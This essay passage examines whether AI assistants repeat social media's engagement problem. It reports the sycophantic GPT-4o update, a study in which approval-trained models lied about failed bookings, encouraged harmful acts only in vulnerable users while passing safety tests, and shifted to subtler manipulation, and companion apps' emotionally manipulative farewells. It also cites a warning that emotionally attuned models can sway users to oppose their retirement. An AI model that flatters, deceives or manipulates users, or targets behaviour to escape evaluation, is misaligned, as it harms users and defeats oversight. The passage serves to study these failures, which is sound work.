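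The case for the faster pace would be much stronger if slowing down delayed urgent goods, or if the limit prevented very few injuries, which is possible under the Elderwand team's lower estimate. The sums are larger in health care, where a day in an American nursing home costs hundreds of dollars. An insurer that never refused to pay for a day would have less to spend on other patients.

### Who pays and who can leave

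A late-night viewer both enjoys the videos and suffers the tired morning, but in a warehouse the shopper gets the parcel while the packer gets the sore back. Customer satisfaction surveys and counts of returning customers would therefore miss the harm. The theorem about incomplete proxies is most worrying here, because the firm can lose what it failed to measure, such as the packers' health, without losing sales.

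Many Amazon workers quit. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the company had been losing about 3% of its hourly staff every week even before the pandemic. This turnover puts less pressure on Amazon than a similar loss of users would put on a platform, as long as it can hire replacements. But an internal Amazon memo from 2021, which the news site Recode published the following year, warned that the company could run out of people to hire in the United States by 2024 if it carried on as before. High turnover also makes gradual injuries harder to trace, because workers may leave before their symptoms appear.

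Patients have even less power. Medicare Advantage members can usually change plans only at certain times of year, which is too slow for someone whose nursing home cover ends in a few days. An appeal can be faster, but the patient has to know about it, be well enough to pursue it and risk having to pay for any days of care that the insurer turns out not to have to cover.

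## Whether AI assistants repeat the pattern

AI assistants could go wrong in the way social media feeds do, because developers train them partly on signs of users' approval. The main worry is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a single-minded pursuit of human approval. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can at least switch to a rival in a minute, whereas a patient in a nursing home can't switch insurers.

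### How approval becomes a reward

An assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a system that first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then trains ChatGPT's model further. OpenAI trains it to imitate good sample answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

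Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to sell candles online, and the developer scores two possible answers with this formula (the numbers are invented):

reward = quality + w × approval

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the plan would lose money | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| Calls the plan brave and inspired | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.40 |

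The candid answer scores higher as long as w is below 1. Above that, training makes the model more likely to flatter candle sellers and anyone else who asks a similar question.

X's feed adds up weighted signals in much the same way, but it can only choose among existing posts. An assistant writes the answer itself, so it can tailor its flattery to what the user has just revealed. The conversation is also private, so nobody else is there to point out a bad plan. However, an assistant's developer has more control over what users read. OpenAI can reward accuracy and get more accurate answers, while X can't make an angry post accurate. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that merely telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

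### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI got the balance wrong in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The effect was like raising w too far in the candle example.

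Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the test results over the testers' hunch and released the update.

The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

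OpenAI admitted that the launch was "the wrong call". In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

By OpenAI's own account, the sycophancy in GPT-4o looks more like the result of negligence than intent. Staff had discussed the risk for a while, and the company's written rules for the model discouraged sycophancy, but no test before launch measured it. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that people in the A/B test had been more likely to come back to the new version each day. If so, OpenAI made the same assumption as Mark Zuckerberg, that people use something more because it is better.

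OpenAI withdrew the update within days, whereas Facebook's staff spent well over a year warning that its 2018 ranking rewarded outrage. But the update's flattery was crude enough that users mocked it online, and a subtler version might have lasted much longer.

### Training on nothing but approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when users' ratings are the only reward. The researchers took a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, had it talk to users simulated by other language models, and repeatedly retrained it on these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

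In one setting, the assistant had to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give the assistant a bad rating if it admitted the error. After training, the model often told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and the model learned to encourage them because they gave it a thumbs-up when it did.

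Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging harmful behaviour, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2% of the simulated users did. Those users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them but still gave everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

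Safeguards helped only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, this filtering led the model to stop lying and instead talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues set up their simulated users to reward bad answers, and they accept that one of their four settings was unrealistic. As far as outsiders know, no developer uses thumbs-up ratings as its only reward. But the problem can arise even if only a small minority of users approve of bad advice, and 2% of 500 million users is 10 million people.

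### Flattery and people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 commercial and freely downloadable models on personal questions. In response to general requests for advice, Reddit users and professional columnists endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of cases, and the models endorsed it far more often.

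Two of the study's other figures are weaker than they look. The models cleared 51% of people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. But according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models could give only two verdicts, so random verdicts would have cleared about half. The models also endorsed harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, in 47% of the replies that clearly took a side. Only about 1,400 of a typical model's roughly 6,500 replies did so, which means it explicitly endorsed around a tenth of the harmful actions. The researchers say that when they counted replies in other ways, models still endorsed actions much more than people did.

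They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with GPT-4o. The researchers had told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

| Compared with people who talked to the critical version | Change |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 25% higher |
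| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher |

Participants were as likely to call the flattering version objective as the critical one. Flattery can be hard to spot when it sounds neutral. In an example from Stanford University, someone had lied to their girlfriend for two years about being unemployed, and a model called this "unconventional" and said it came from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

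The experiment compared a flattering assistant with a critical one because answers meant to be neutral often came across as approval. We therefore can't tell how much the flattering assistant raised people's confidence and how much the critical one lowered it. The researchers also didn't know who was right in each quarrel, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The other two experiments avoid this second problem by using cases in which Reddit users had blamed the poster. The effects were larger in these experiments, but participants only imagined being in the poster's place.

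A company that compared these two versions in an A/B test would probably choose the flattering one, which people rated as better, trusted more and wanted to use again. The tests of the 11 models ended in August 2025, and developers have since replaced the commercial ones, so we can't use the results to judge whether the assistants sold in late 2026 still flatter people.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

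Companion apps simulate a friend or partner, and many earn money from adverts as well as paid extras, which gives their makers a strong reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges. Five of the apps responded with emotional pressure or a lure in 37% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did.

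The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies, after which everyone was free to leave. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to abandon the app. (The plain goodbye was a little blander in the second experiment.)

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to abandon the app (0–100) |
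|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

People who were promised one more thing kept talking out of curiosity, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. Of 250 people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In the two-selves model, the apps had increased moreishness, the pull to continue, without increasing value.

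Defenders of technology firms say that exploitation drives customers away, and the last column partly supports them. A firm whose chatbot threatens or pleads with people can expect to lose some customers. But promising one more thing kept people longest without making them more inclined to abandon the app, so the market gives firms little reason to stop doing it.

The time at stake was less than a minute and a half, and the participants were paid volunteers rather than lonely people with a companion they had known for months. It is also unclear from the audit why the apps reply as they do. On three of them, the researchers talked to popular characters, and on Character.ai users create the characters. Some of the clingy farewells may come from how users wrote those characters rather than from an attempt to raise engagement.

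### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users revolted again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user mourned "my ChatGPT-40, best AI friend and emotional support cryptid", and another complained of losing a partner in a creative business. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping the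 model, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights.

Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, although the share must have been higher among the paying customers who had the option.

Critics can treat the protesters' attachment to GPT-4o as a symptom of how the model was optimised. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence people to oppose its retirement. On this view, the protesters' devotion is poor evidence that GPT-4o was good for them. The paper also disputes the popular complaint that the later models had lost their empathy.

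Unlike the late-night viewer who meant to go to bed at eleven, the protesters did what they said they wanted to do. They explained in public, over several months, why they wanted to keep using the model. They are a counterexample to the claim that people don't want what they engage with, though they may still have been wrong about what was good for them. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, and found that those who used it most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But this may be because lonely people talked to it more. Better evidence would come from tracking people's wellbeing before and after they lost GPT-4o, ideally alongside a similar group who kept it.

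The retirement also poses a problem for critics. According to Wu, OpenAI presented GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", which is the kind of restraint critics ask for. OpenAI also said that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people use, which is an argument from efficiency. To someone who had lost a companion, the company was putting efficiency ahead of a human relationship. One of the users quoted by Lai wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

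### Adverts, subscriptions and return visits

In an August 2025 statement, "What we're optimizing ChatGPT for", OpenAI said it didn't judge success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people left having done what they came to do. It said it also looked at whether they came back each day, week or month, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits are also an engagement metric, and the sycophantic update reportedly did well on them. According to The New York Times, an internal memo that October set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A company can pursue such a goal by making its product more useful, but a team under pressure to meet it has less reason to object to a model that people like too much.

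Advertising could strengthen this pressure. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in the United States on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that adverts wouldn't influence the answers and repeated that it didn't optimise for time spent. The next month Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, said Claude would remain free of adverts, because advertising would give the company a reason to prolong conversations when a short one might be more useful. Anthropic could make this promise more easily because it already earned most of its money from businesses and subscribers.

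Suppose someone has a leaking tap. A good assistant solves the problem in two answers and a chatty one takes ten. If each answer costs the firm one cent to generate and carries an advert worth three cents, the firm makes 4 cents from the good assistant and 20 cents from the chatty one. If the user pays a flat monthly fee instead, the good assistant costs the firm 2 cents and the chatty one costs it 10. (These prices are invented.)

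Defenders of AI assistants can argue that subscriptions reward usefulness. This argument is stronger for assistants than for video, because the computing power for every answer costs the company money. It works best when customers can check the results. A programmer soon notices code that doesn't run and may cancel, but someone whose assistant took their side in a quarrel may never find out that the assistant was wrong, and may renew because it was so understanding. Many of the people who campaigned to bring back GPT-4o were paying customers.

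Evidence from the companion apps is inconclusive. All five that used manipulative farewells sold premium extras. Three also carried adverts, including PolyBuzz, which had the highest rate of such farewells, and Chai, which had the lowest.

### Warmth without flattery

People value warmth, and a developer that provides it isn't necessarily exploiting them. De Freitas and colleagues note that, in their earlier research, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. A critic who wants every assistant to be impersonal would also be putting one value ahead of another.

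An assistant can be warm without agreeing with everything. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies separately from their verdict. A flattering verdict had a large effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends, but a friendly tone had no significant effect. An assistant could therefore be kind to the candle seller while explaining that the plan would lose money. OpenAI now lets users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, which gives people who miss GPT-4o some of what they asked for.

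Warmth and flattery may be hard to separate in training. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute trained five language models to be warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad. A developer that offers a warmth setting therefore needs to check that turning it up doesn't make the answers less accurate.
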